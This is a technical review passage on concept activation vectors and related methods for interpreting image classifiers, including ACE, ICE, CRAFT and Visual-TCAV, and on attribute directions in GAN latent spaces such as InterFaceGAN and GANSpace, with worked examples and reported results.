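On the birds, a correct TCAV score should be far from 0.5, because the network can recognize a class only by its defining part. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the separating vectors gave scores closer to it. For wings in VGG-16, noisy negative contributions from the rest of the image outweighed the positive contribution at the wing, so the SVM vector's total sensitivity was negative. In ResNet-18, every method got a perfect result. The authors attribute this to poorly localized concepts, but ResNet-18, like GoogLeNet, ends in averaging and one linear layer,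 which pushes any vector's score towards 0 or 1. Measuring distance from 0.5 also ignores sign, so a score of 0 counts as much as a score of 1.

The best evidence comes from experiments that try to correct shortcuts a network has learned. A network that has seen timestamps only on melanomas may learn to diagnose melanoma from the timestamp. To correct this, the researchers continued training with a penalty equal to the square of the output's derivative along the timestamp vector. The penalty makes the network less sensitive to that direction, but it helps only if the vector represents timestamps. The table gives each network's accuracy on test images that all carry a timestamp.

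| Network | No correction | SVM vector | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Accuracy on images without timestamps fell by at most 0.02 with the difference of means. In VGG-16, the share of the prediction that an attribution method assigned to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of means and to 55% with the SVM vector.

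The difference of means has a large advantage only in some cases. A logistic regression vector reached 0.69 in ResNet-50 and 0.72 in the transformer, almost as good as the difference of means. For sticking plasters, a real artifact in the skin photos, all methods had nearly the same accuracy, probably because the networks had not relied much on the plasters. Pahde and colleagues still recommend separating vectors for detecting whether a concept is present in an image, though the difference of means is better for changing how the network represents the concept.

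### Concepts that occur together

The difference of means removes the influence of brightness only if the striped photos and the other photos are equally bright on average. If the striped photos are brighter, both kinds of vector include brightness, and collecting more photos of the same kind does not change that.

*Explaining Explainability* studied this with Elements, a synthetic dataset of images that each contain several simple shapes, with controllable colour, texture, size and position. The paper trained networks on three versions of the data. In the first version, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle.

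The CAVs for red and triangle had no positive association in the first version, but their cosine similarity rose with each version, and in the third they were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for concepts that exclude each other often had negative cosine similarity. For example, the vector for red pointed partly away from those for blue and green, so a step along it means "less blue" as well as "more red".

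This changed the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and triangles. In the first version, only those two concepts had high scores across several layers. In the second, red also had a high score, although the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. The researchers conclude that the network probably did not use red and that the score was misleading.

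The conclusion is plausible, but the accuracy shows only that the network can recognize striped triangles of other colours. Red was a reliable sign of a triangle in that dataset, so it could still have added to the logit. The TCAV score cannot distinguish between the two explanations because a concept's score includes the contributions of correlated concepts, a general problem that *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes.

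The comparison images can also introduce unwanted content. *Explaining Explainability* shows this with a medical example. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma and built CAVs for signs that dermatologists use, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. With random skin photos as the comparison, the linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. With photos that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%.

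But with these better classifiers, the vector for regular vessels was most similar to the vector for irregular vessels. Their cosine was 0.11, while the regular-vessel vector's cosine with every other concept vector was zero or negative. The researchers suspect this happened because both vectors used the same comparison photos. Geometry supports this explanation. If the averages of the three groups formed an equilateral triangle, the vectors from the comparison group to the other two would be 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5. Both vectors may therefore partly mean "has visible vessels". A relative CAV, trained on regular against irregular vessels, would remove this shared part.

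The problem was not apparent from the TCAV scores. Many were consistent across layers, and irregular signs had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The researchers nevertheless decided that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores. A user who had checked only significance and plausibility would probably have accepted the scores.

### Layers that disagree

A CAV belongs to one layer, but people usually want to know whether the network as a whole uses a concept. *Explaining Explainability* has a strict definition of when vectors in two layers mean the same thing. Let $f$ be the part of the network between the layers. Vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every input's activation $a$ at the earlier layer,

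$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

The equation fails even for a single ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. If $v_1 = 1$, adding $v_1$ to $a = 2$ raises the output by 1, but adding it to $a = -3$ leaves the output at zero, so no single $v_2$ fits both. The researchers prove that, for a differentiable $f$, the equation can hold for all activations only if $f$ is a linear function plus a function that repeats after each step of $v_1$. A trained network is very unlikely to have that form.

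They then measured the mismatch for stripes between two late layers of a ResNet-50. Ordinary CAVs matched better than random vectors did. Even a vector optimized to match left some error, so better training of the CAVs would not remove the problem. Exact agreement was never likely, so in practice it matters more how often the layers lead to opposite conclusions.

In one Elements network, the TCAV score for the concept "cross" indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although linear classifiers could detect shapes with more than 93% accuracy at each layer. In the ResNet-50, stripes appeared to make tiger and leopard predictions more likely at the penultimate layer tested, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity. This change may be partly because the gradients become more similar in later layers.

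The researchers estimated how common such disagreements are by counting the layers whose TCAV score was above that of random CAVs. They converted the count to a scale from 0 (the layers split evenly) to 1 (all agree). The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet-50. At least a quarter of the layers differed from the majority in 23% of the Elements cases and 14% of the ResNet cases. So a result from one layer usually holds at most others, but not reliably enough to report without checking them.

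### Stripes on the left

In a convolutional layer, a CAV has a separate entry for every channel at every position in the grid. It can therefore represent "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes". Researchers made this visible by computing the length of the vector formed by the CAV's channel values at each position. Where this length is close to zero, the gradient contributes almost nothing to the TCAV score.

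When the example images had stripes in all positions, the lengths averaged over many CAVs were about equal across the grid. When the stripes were always on one side, the lengths were larger on that side. The researchers then trained a network on a class defined as "striped triangles on the left". CAVs from stripes on the left had high TCAV scores for this class, while CAVs from stripes on the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. CAVs made from examples with the concept in one position can therefore show whether a network's response to the concept depends on its position.

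The same effect is a problem when it is unintended. In the melanoma example, the vector for dark borders was strong only along the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example photos hardly changed this, but improved the classifier's accuracy and made the TCAV scores significant at more layers. Rulers are another possible shortcut. Even after flipping, their score was above chance at one layer and below chance at a later one.

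### How far the random images move the vector

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, measured how much the vector changes with the random images. For each concept, they trained 30 CAVs using 60 concept images and a new set of 60 random photos each time. In Inception V3, two SVM vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of only 0.34, or an angle of 70 degrees. Across seven networks, the average ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. Some of this variation comes from randomness in the SVM training procedure rather than from the photos.

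Wenkmann and Garreau also derived the $1/N$ fall in variance that they measured. They keep the concept images fixed and let the number $N$ of random images grow. If $\beta_N$ is the CAV from a logistic regression, they prove that

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, V)$$

where $\beta_\infty$ is a fixed vector and $V$ a fixed covariance matrix. As $N$ grows, CAVs from different random sets thus lie ever closer to $\beta_\infty$. The proof assumes that the random activations surround the average concept activation on all sides, that extreme values are rare, and that $\beta_N$ does settle on a single vector. The same rate holds for SVMs and for the difference of means.

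The theorem is about stability, not about what $\beta_\infty$ represents. The limit is still a separating vector that depends on the chosen concept images.

Concept images are often scarce. A typical concept in Broden, a standard labelled collection, has about 50. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat these images as a random sample too, and derive the covariance of the difference of means:

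$$\frac{\Sigma_+}{n_+} + \frac{\Sigma_-}{n_-}$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of concept and comparison images, and $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariances of their activations. Adding comparison images shrinks only the second term. If there are 50 images of each kind and the covariances are equal, adding random photos to the comparison set can at most halve the variance.

The expected vector is $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, so it also depends on the kind of comparison images the user picks, such as random photos or pure noise. Schnoor and colleagues call this choice rather arbitrary and say earlier work largely overlooked it. Published work also shows that people can deliberately manipulate CAV explanations.

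### Which remedy solves which problem

Retraining with many random sets and averaging the resulting vectors reduces only the variation due to the choice of random images. In the two-number example, an average of 500 separating vectors still has a negative weight on brightness.

Using the difference of means removes that weight and makes the vector more stable. FastCAV, a simple version of this, subtracts the average of all the activations from the average for the concept images and scales the result to length one. When the two groups are the same size, this gives the same direction as the difference of means. The average cosine between vectors from different random sets rose to between 0.60 and 0.83. For Inception V3, FastCAV computed a vector in 0.4 seconds instead of 45, and on average it was 46 times faster than the SVM. More recent methods such as *ConEx* (2026) also compute their CAVs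 as a difference of means.

Unlike Pahde and colleagues, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the difference of means separated the groups slightly better than the SVM in six of the seven networks. One likely reason is that each activation had hundreds of thousands of numbers, and 120 images were too few to learn which variations to cancel. They also report that the two methods' vectors had an average cosine of 0.81 to 0.90, and they treat them as interchangeable. But similar vectors can still lead to different conclusions. The two vectors in the two-number example have a cosine of 0.78, and the derivative there had the wrong sign.

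Schnoor and colleagues show that ridge regression, a linear classifier with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, gives nearly the difference of means when $\lambda$ is large. In the two-number example, adding $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the covariance matrix gives the direction $(1 + \lambda, -0.8)$. The angle to the difference of means falls from 39 degrees at $\lambda = 0$ to 22 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 5 at $\lambda = 9$. The choice of $\lambda$, which many users leave at its default, can therefore change what a CAV represents.

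Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed concept activation regions because a flat boundary may not separate a concept's examples from other images. Striped animals and striped shirts, for example, could form two separate clusters. The method uses a classifier with a curved boundary and represents the concept as a region of activation space. Wenkmann and Garreau found that its computing time grew with the square of the number of random images, while that of the other methods grew linearly. Because a region has no single direction, the method does not provide one vector to add to every image.

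*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) keeps a single vector but fits it to the border between two concepts. The method selects pairs of activations, one from each concept, on opposite sides of the border. It then searches for the vector most similar to the differences between the paired activations. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, such a vector raised the target digit's logit more than the corresponding CAV did for almost every pair of digits. It also lowered the other digit's logit more.

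Walker also tested whether the vector between digits 1 and 2 plus the vector between 2 and 3 resembles the vector between 1 and 3. Boundary vectors passed this test more often than CAVs. Differences of means always pass, since $(\mu_1 - \mu_2) + (\mu_2 - \mu_3) = \mu_1 - \mu_3$. Walker compared boundary vectors only with CAVs, so the experiment does not show that searching for border pairs improves on simple averages.

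None of these methods separates concepts that always occur together in the examples. *Explaining Explainability* mostly offers checks: comparing the CAVs of related concepts, repeating the analysis at several layers, and mapping the vector's strength across the image. If the vectors for red and triangle have a high cosine similarity, a score for one may reflect the other. To find out which of the two the network uses, the user needs images that show them apart, such as red squares and green triangles.

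## Concept vectors found without labelled examples

A person who builds a CAV must first guess which concepts the network might use and find images of them, so a concept that nobody thinks of never gets a score. Three methods published between 2019 and 2022, ACE, ICE and CRAFT, instead search the network's activations on ordinary images of one class for recurring patterns, which a person then names.

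### Clustering pieces of images

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations) makes its concept images from the class images. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) took 50 images of a class and cut each one up three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. They enlarged each segment to the network's input size and recorded its activation in a late layer of Inception-V3. They then grouped the segments into 25 clusters by running k-means on these activations, which repeatedly assigns every point to the nearest of $k$ centres and moves each centre to the average of its points.

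ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster and drops clusters that are small or come from only a few images. TCAV then scores each remaining cluster as it would a set of examples collected by a person. ACE cuts about 7,250 segments from 50 images and keeps at most 1,000 of them.

The method can find concepts an analyst might not have thought to test. For basketball, the most important cluster showed players' jerseys, not the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images the researchers inspected contained a jersey.

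To test whether the clusters were coherent, thirty people picked the odd one out of six images. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. Naming the clusters was harder, and on average 56% of participants described a cluster with its most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". ACE also returned near-duplicates, such as separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea.

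The researchers then removed segments from 1,000 new images. After they removed the five top-ranked concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. The researchers also pasted segments of a class's four top concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still recognized more than 80% of these collages. Both experiments changed pixels, so they show that the segments matter to the classifier, but not that a step along a cluster's vector has the same effect in every image.

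### One formula with different constraints

Clustering is a special case of a more general procedure, as Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, point out. Put the activations of $n$ images or image pieces in a matrix $A$, with one row for each. The aim is to write every row as a weighted sum of the same few vectors:

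$$A \approx UV^{T}$$

The $k$ columns of $V$ are the vectors, together called a dictionary, and each row of $U$ has the coefficients for one image. K-means, principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) all minimize the squared error of this approximation. They differ in what they allow $U$ and $V$ to contain. (Sparse autoencoders fit the same formula, with a network that computes $U$.)

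Suppose a layer has three channels and there are four image pieces:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The right-hand side is the NMF solution for two vectors, which one can find by hand. NMF allows no negative numbers in $U$ or $V$, so terms can't cancel. The top row of $A$ starts with a positive number and ends with a zero, so one vector in the dictionary must do the same. The row below starts with a zero and ends with a positive number, so the second vector must too. The top row can't contain any of the second vector, because its last number would then be positive. The top row is therefore a multiple of the first vector alone, which gives $(1, 1, 0)$. By the same reasoning, the second vector is $(0, 1, 1)$. The first and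 last channels are then the coefficients, and the middle channel is their sum.

If $(1, 1, 0)$ stands for stripes and $(0, 1, 1)$ for grass, the piece $(2, 3, 1)$ is two parts stripes and one part grass. The table shows how each method represents this piece.

| Method | Constraint | Two vectors | Piece (2, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | One coefficient is 1, the rest are 0 | (2, 2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5, 2) | 1 and 0, giving (2, 2.5, 0.5) |
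| PCA | Vectors are perpendicular and have length one (scaling omitted here) | (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1) | 1.5 and 0.5, giving (2, 3, 1) |
| NMF | No negative numbers | (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | 2 and 1, giving (2, 3, 1) |

K-means must put the piece in one cluster, so some grass ends up in the vector for stripes. PCA rebuilds the piece exactly, but its vectors represent "stripes and grass together" and "stripes minus grass". No other method has a lower squared error for a given number of vectors, but PCA's constraint is unrelated to how concepts combine. Removing the piece's $(1, 2, 1)$ part leaves $(0.5, 0, -0.5)$, which no image can produce after a ReLU. PCA also tends to miss anything that barely varies, such as a dog's head that appears in every dog photo.

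NMF separates stripes from grass here only because some pieces contain one without the other. If the matrix had only its last two rows, the vectors $(2, 3, 1)$ and $(1, 3, 2)$ would fit just as well, and each mixes both concepts. Like labelled CAVs, automatic discovery therefore has difficulty separating concepts that always occur together.

Fel and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, so all three dictionaries left out a good deal. They also compared vectors extracted from different subsets of the data, with zero meaning identical vectors. K-means scored 0.08, NMF 0.14 and PCA 0.38. They recommend NMF as a compromise, which seems reasonable, though the errors differ less than one might expect from the theory.

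### Rebuilding the activation

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) presents ICE, which factorizes a matrix of activations, $A$, into coefficients and a dictionary of vectors. Each position in the activation grid becomes a separate row of $A$, so a 7×7 grid gives 49 rows per image. Each dictionary vector has one number per channel and applies at every position. Multiplying the coefficients by the dictionary gives an approximate activation. The rest of the network can turn this into class scores, which ICE uses to check how much of the prediction an explanation preserves.

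At the last convolutional stage, where only averaging and a linear layer follow, the class score splits into a sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_j \bar{u}_j\,(v_j \cdot w) + \bar{r} \cdot w + b$$

Here $\bar{u}_j$ is the average coefficient of vector $v_j$ over the grid, $w$ and $b$ are the class's weights and constant, and $\bar{r}$ is the average residual of the factorization. ICE reports $v_j \cdot w$ as the importance of $v_j$. This number keeps the size of the effect, which a TCAV score discards. It is the same for every image, as it would be for any vector at this stage.

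Zhang and colleagues compared the methods with 5 to 50 vectors per class. PCA preserved the predictions best, with NMF close behind and k-means last. With 30 or more vectors, replacing the activations with their PCA or NMF approximations lowered accuracy by 2–5%. The test used only five candidate classes per image, which made it easier than choosing among all 1,000.

They also ran a study with 157 people. Each participant saw an image with one component highlighted and chose which of five sets of example images matched it. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

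| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF scored clearly higher than PCA in all three settings, but significantly higher than k-means only with Inception-V3. PCA, which rebuilt the predictions best, thus produced the components that people found hardest to recognize. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the PCA group got half as many answers right as the NMF group but was just as confident, at about 78%.

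### Crops and sub-concepts

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) replaces ACE's segments with rectangular crops, which need no grey filling around them. It averages each crop's activations over the grid and factorizes the results with NMF, using 25 vectors. It selects images by the network's prediction, not the label, so they include ones the network misclassified. For example, a ResNet-50 classified a photo of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential components looked like dirt, which is common in images of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow.

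They criticize ICE for treating grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. ICE's formula does not do this, since all positions share the same dictionary, though each has its own coefficients.

A component can still mix several concepts, because the activations of a class draw together towards the end of a classifier and distinct concepts may merge. CRAFT therefore takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for an unclear component and factorizes their activations again at an earlier layer, which splits the component into sub-concepts. Laypeople asked to find the intruder among five crops were right 61% of the time when the other four came from the original component, and 67% when they came from a sub-concept. Machine-learning experts improved from 70% to 75%, which was not statistically significant. When asked whether a crop fitted better with crops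 from the component or from the sub-concept, both laypeople and experts chose the sub-concept about three times in four.

To rank components, CRAFT multiplies each coefficient by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1 and recomputes the class score $Y$. The total Sobol index of component $i$ is the share of the variation in $Y$ that remains, on average, when all the other multipliers stay fixed:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

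If stripes contribute $+2$ to a score and grass $-1$, and the effects add up, their Sobol indices are $4/5$ and $1/5$. The index gives the size of each effect without its sign, while TCAV uses only the sign. On 100,000 images, setting the top-ranked coefficients to zero lowered the class score faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking. Unlike ACE's, this experiment changes the activation along the vectors, but it measures only a class score, so it can't show what else the change affects.

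Fel and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people predict a network's output on new images. They divided the accuracy of participants who had seen explanations by the accuracy of those who had seen none.

On a husky-or-wolf task with a biased network, CRAFT scored 1.53, ACE 1.15 and the best heatmap method 1.34. CRAFT scored 1.38 without its own heatmaps, so they accounted for part of its lead. On a task with images of leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15 and ACE 1.05, but two ordinary heatmap methods reached 1.13. On two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87 and ACE 0.78, so people did worse with the explanations than without them. Each group had 22 to 32 people, so only the husky result is strong evidence that concepts help people more than heatmaps do.

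### Two meanings of "CAV"

These papers call their dictionary vectors CAVs, although no labelled concept defines them. Unlike the original CAVs, these vectors need no comparison set, because they are meant to reconstruct activations rather than separate two groups of images. In the terms Pahde and colleagues borrowed from neuroimaging, they are closer to patterns than to filters.

A component found this way is not always a good direction to add to an activation. The two k-means centres in the example have a cosine similarity of 0.79 because both include the large middle channel that all the pieces share. Adding the "stripes" centre would therefore also strengthen much of what the "grass" centre represents. Subtracting the "grass" centre from the "stripes" centre removes the shared part and gives $(1.5, 0, -1.5)$, but adding this vector would weaken "grass" as well as strengthen "stripes",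 as a relative CAV would.

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) requires activations with no negative values. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that the outputs of ReLUs and other non-negative activation functions meet this condition. Many newer networks use activation functions that can produce negative values. Ranking the components requires a class score, which image generators don't have, but researchers have since applied clustering and factorization to a diffusion model.

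Someone must also look at the top-ranked crops and decide what they have in common. CRAFT's developers acknowledge that some components are hard to name and that naming them invites confirmation bias. The researchers chose the word "jersey", but the same crops could also show bright cloth or a team's colours.

### Visual-TCAV and generated concept images

Automatic discovery may not find the concept a user cares about, so *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) returns to concepts chosen by the user. The method computes a difference-of-means vector and averages it over the grid. This removes the concept's position and leaves one number per channel. Weighting an image's channels by these numbers gives a map of where the network detects the concept.

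To measure importance, they follow a class score $z_k$ along a straight path from an all-zero activation to the image's activation $F$:

$$\mathrm{IG}^k = F \odot \int_0^1 \nabla z_k(tF)\,dt$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The result is each activation entry's share of the change in the score. Visual-TCAV keeps the positive shares, weights them by the concept vector and the map, and adds them up. In one image of an ox that a network misclassified as a dalmatian, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit.

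The researchers trained five networks on images of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, with letter tags on 0% to 100% of the images, and then tested them on images with wrong tags. The more a network's accuracy fell, the more it must have relied on the tags. Visual-TCAV's values followed this pattern, while TCAV gave high scores to both tags and objects in all the networks trained with tags. The comparison may have put TCAV at an unnecessary disadvantage. The Visual-TCAV values came from the last convolutional layer, and if the TCAV scores did too, each CAV's score could only be 0 or 1, as at the same stage of GoogLeNet.

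Visual-TCAV still needs about 30 to 50 example images per concept. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tried generating such images from a prompt in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*. They made 200 images for each of 41 concepts with each of three generators (Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1). They then compared the resulting concept vectors with those from real photos in four classifiers.

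The average cosine was between 0.54 and 0.59, an angle of about 55 degrees. Vectors from different subsets of generated images were more similar to each other than vectors from different subsets of real photos, probably because the generated images varied less. This similarity is therefore weak evidence that the generated images represent the concept well.

The importance scores could differ a great deal. For "spotted" and the dalmatian class, the average Visual-TCAV score was 0.171 with real photos and between 0.018 and 0.032 with generated ones. Astolfi and colleagues also used an image editor to remove each concept from the class images. The score then fell by an average of 0.031 with vectors from real photos, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 with those from generated images. Part of that gap arises because the generated images usually gave lower scores to begin with. Real photos aren't a perfect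 standard either, since their backgrounds and accompanying objects also affect the vector.

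## Concept directions in GANs and autoencoders

With an image generator, unlike a classifier, researchers can see directly whether a step along a concept vector adds the concept. By 2019, researchers were constructing almost the same vector as a CAV inside generators, under another name, to edit generated faces.

### The latent code

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. After training, the generator alone is used to make images. Its input, the latent code $z$, is typically a list of 512 numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The generator maps each code to one image, and moving gradually from one code to another changes the image gradually.

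Generators differ in where the code enters. PGGAN, an early generator of high-resolution faces, feeds $z$ only to its first convolutional layer. StyleGAN first passes $z$ through a small eight-layer network, which outputs a list of 512 numbers, $w$, and feeds $w$ to every convolutional layer. So $z$ is the network's input, and $w$ is an activation like those in a classifier. Researchers call the spaces of $z$ and $w$ $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\mathcal{W}$.

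### InterFaceGAN

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced InterFaceGAN and used it to find directions for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. They generated 500,000 faces with PGGAN and scored each face for all five attributes with a ResNet-50 trained on labelled celebrity photos. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a linear SVM on the latent codes of 70% of them. The normal to the separating plane, scaled to length one, is the attribute's direction $n$. To edit a face, they replaced its code $z$ with $z + \alpha n$ and ran the generator again.

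| Step | CAV | InterFaceGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Concept examples | Photos that a person collects | Generated faces with the highest attribute scores |
| Comparison examples | Usually random images | Generated faces with the lowest scores |
| Numbers to separate | A classifier's activations at one layer | A generator's latent codes |
| Vector | Unit normal to the separating plane | Unit normal to the separating plane |
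| Use | Derivative of a class score along the vector | New image from the code plus a multiple of the vector |

The comparison examples make $n$ more like a relative CAV, such as one for old against young. Codes in $\mathcal{Z}$ also vary equally in all directions, so the separating vector and the difference of means should point in nearly the same direction, although they often don't in a classifier.

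The table below shows the percentage of codes on the correct side of each plane. The clear cases are the 30% of high- and low-scoring faces that the SVM did not train on.

| Test faces | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 clear cases | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
| 480,000 other faces | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

Accuracy on the clear cases is high partly because they leave out everyone in between, such as middle-aged people. Some errors on the other faces may come from the ResNet-50, which is less reliable on ambiguous faces.

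All five directions worked for editing, forwards and backwards. Faces turned smoothly, although the SVM had learned only to separate left from right. The generator could also produce profile views that were rare in its training photos. Shen and colleagues found a direction for image quality by labelling 4,000 flawed images, and used it to repair visible defects.

The edits worked only over a limited distance. For a random code, $n \cdot z$ is a standard normal number, so it falls outside the range −5 to 5 less than once in a million draws. When an edit moved a code more than 5 units from the plane, the result no longer looked like the same person. *High Resolution Face Editing with Masked GAN Latent Code Optimization* (2021) repeated the method on StyleGAN2 as a baseline and reported a similar problem, with small steps barely changing the attribute and large ones usually changing the person's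 identity.

### Age, gender and eyeglasses

InterFaceGAN assumes that the score for attribute $j$ is proportional to the code's projection on that attribute's direction, $s_j = \lambda_j\, n_j \cdot z$. A step of size $\alpha$ along the direction for attribute $i$ then changes score $j$ by

$$\Delta s_j = \alpha\,\lambda_j\,(n_i \cdot n_j)$$

An age edit therefore leaves gender unchanged only if the two directions are perpendicular. The numbers in $z$ are independent and have a variance of one, so $n_i \cdot n_j$ should also equal the correlation between the two scores across random faces, and the measurements roughly agree with this.

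| Pair | Cosine between directions | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |

For pairs that include pose or smile, both values were within 0.10 of zero. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper, found similar correlations in the photos used to train PGGAN. Older people in those photos were more often men and more often wore glasses.

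The longer paper also measured side effects by editing 2,000 faces and scoring them again. In PGGAN, an age edit raised the age score by 0.50, the gender score (towards male) by 0.35 and the eyeglasses score by 0.08. An eyeglasses edit raised the eyeglasses score by 0.24, the age score by 0.19 and the gender score by 0.37. The eyeglasses direction separated the clear cases with 95.6% accuracy, but editing with it changed the gender score more than the eyeglasses score, so it was much better for detecting eyeglasses than for adding them.

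Adding glasses affects age more than ageing affects glasses. The formula predicts this difference, even though the cosine is the same both ways, because $\lambda_j$ differs between attributes. If all the edits used the same step size, the effects on the target attributes imply that $\alpha\lambda$ is 0.50 for age and 0.24 for eyeglasses. Multiplying these by the cosine of 0.38 gives predicted side effects of 0.19 on age and 0.09 on eyeglasses, almost exactly the measured values. The linear model thus explains these average side effects well, at least in PGGAN. However, the same classifier apparently labelled the original faces and scored the edited ones, so its mistakes could affect both the labels and the scores.

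To remove a side effect, Shen and colleagues subtract the part of one direction that lies along the other:

$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\,n_2$$

A step along $n_1'$ leaves the projection on $n_2$ unchanged. For age and gender, whose directions have a cosine of 0.49, the new direction has a length of 0.87. Rescaled to length one, it still moves a code 87% as far along the age direction as the original did, so removing the side effect weakens the age edit only slightly. The example faces grew older without becoming more male. The researchers also added glasses while holding age and gender fixed, although in one example the hair blended into the background. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) later used the same projection in diffusion models.

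Projection does not help in StyleGAN's $\mathcal{W}$ space because almost all the attribute directions there are already perpendicular. Edits have fewer side effects than in $\mathcal{Z}$, but making a face older could still add glasses. Shen and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN learned an age direction that includes glasses but is perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction, so there is almost nothing to subtract. Codes in $\mathcal{W}$ need not vary equally in all directions, so a cosine of zero no longer implies that two scores are uncorrelated. Only inspecting the images will therefore reveal whether an edit is entangled.

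Another way to limit side effects in StyleGAN is to edit only some layers, since each layer receives its own copy of $w$. Shen and colleagues divided the 18 layers into five groups and edited one group at a time. Editing the first two layers raised the pose score by 0.42, compared with 0.51 for all layers. Editing the third and fourth layers raised the gender score by 0.44, compared with 0.45 for all layers. Editing the last ten layers had almost no effect on any of the five attributes.

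### Principal components of the code

InterFaceGAN can find directions only for attributes that have a classifier. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) needs no classifier because it applies PCA to a generator's codes, much as other researchers have applied it to a classifier's activations. It draws a million random codes $z$, computes $w$ for each one and finds the principal components of the $w$ vectors. Adding a multiple of a component to $w$ then edits the image.

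BigGAN, which generates many classes of object, has no $w$, so the researchers applied PCA to the activations of its first linear layer. They then used linear regression to find the direction in $\mathcal{Z}$ that best matched each component.

The paper compares principal components with random directions. When the researchers fixed a cat image's first eight principal coordinates and randomized the other 504, the pose and camera angle stayed about the same while the cat's appearance and background changed. Randomizing only the first eight had the opposite effect. When they used eight random directions instead, fixing those directions preserved almost nothing of the original image, and randomizing them barely changed it.

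Only the first 20 components made large changes to layout and viewpoint, and the first 100 of the face model's 512 components accounted for 85% of the variance. Härkönen and colleagues picked and named the edits by hand. They showed that people can name some components, but did not report what share.

Many components changed several properties at once. The second component of the face model changed both head rotation and gender, though applying it only to the first three layers gave a purer rotation. Other properties stayed entangled even when edits applied to only some layers. For example, making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. The components tended to be slightly more entangled than InterFaceGAN's directions.

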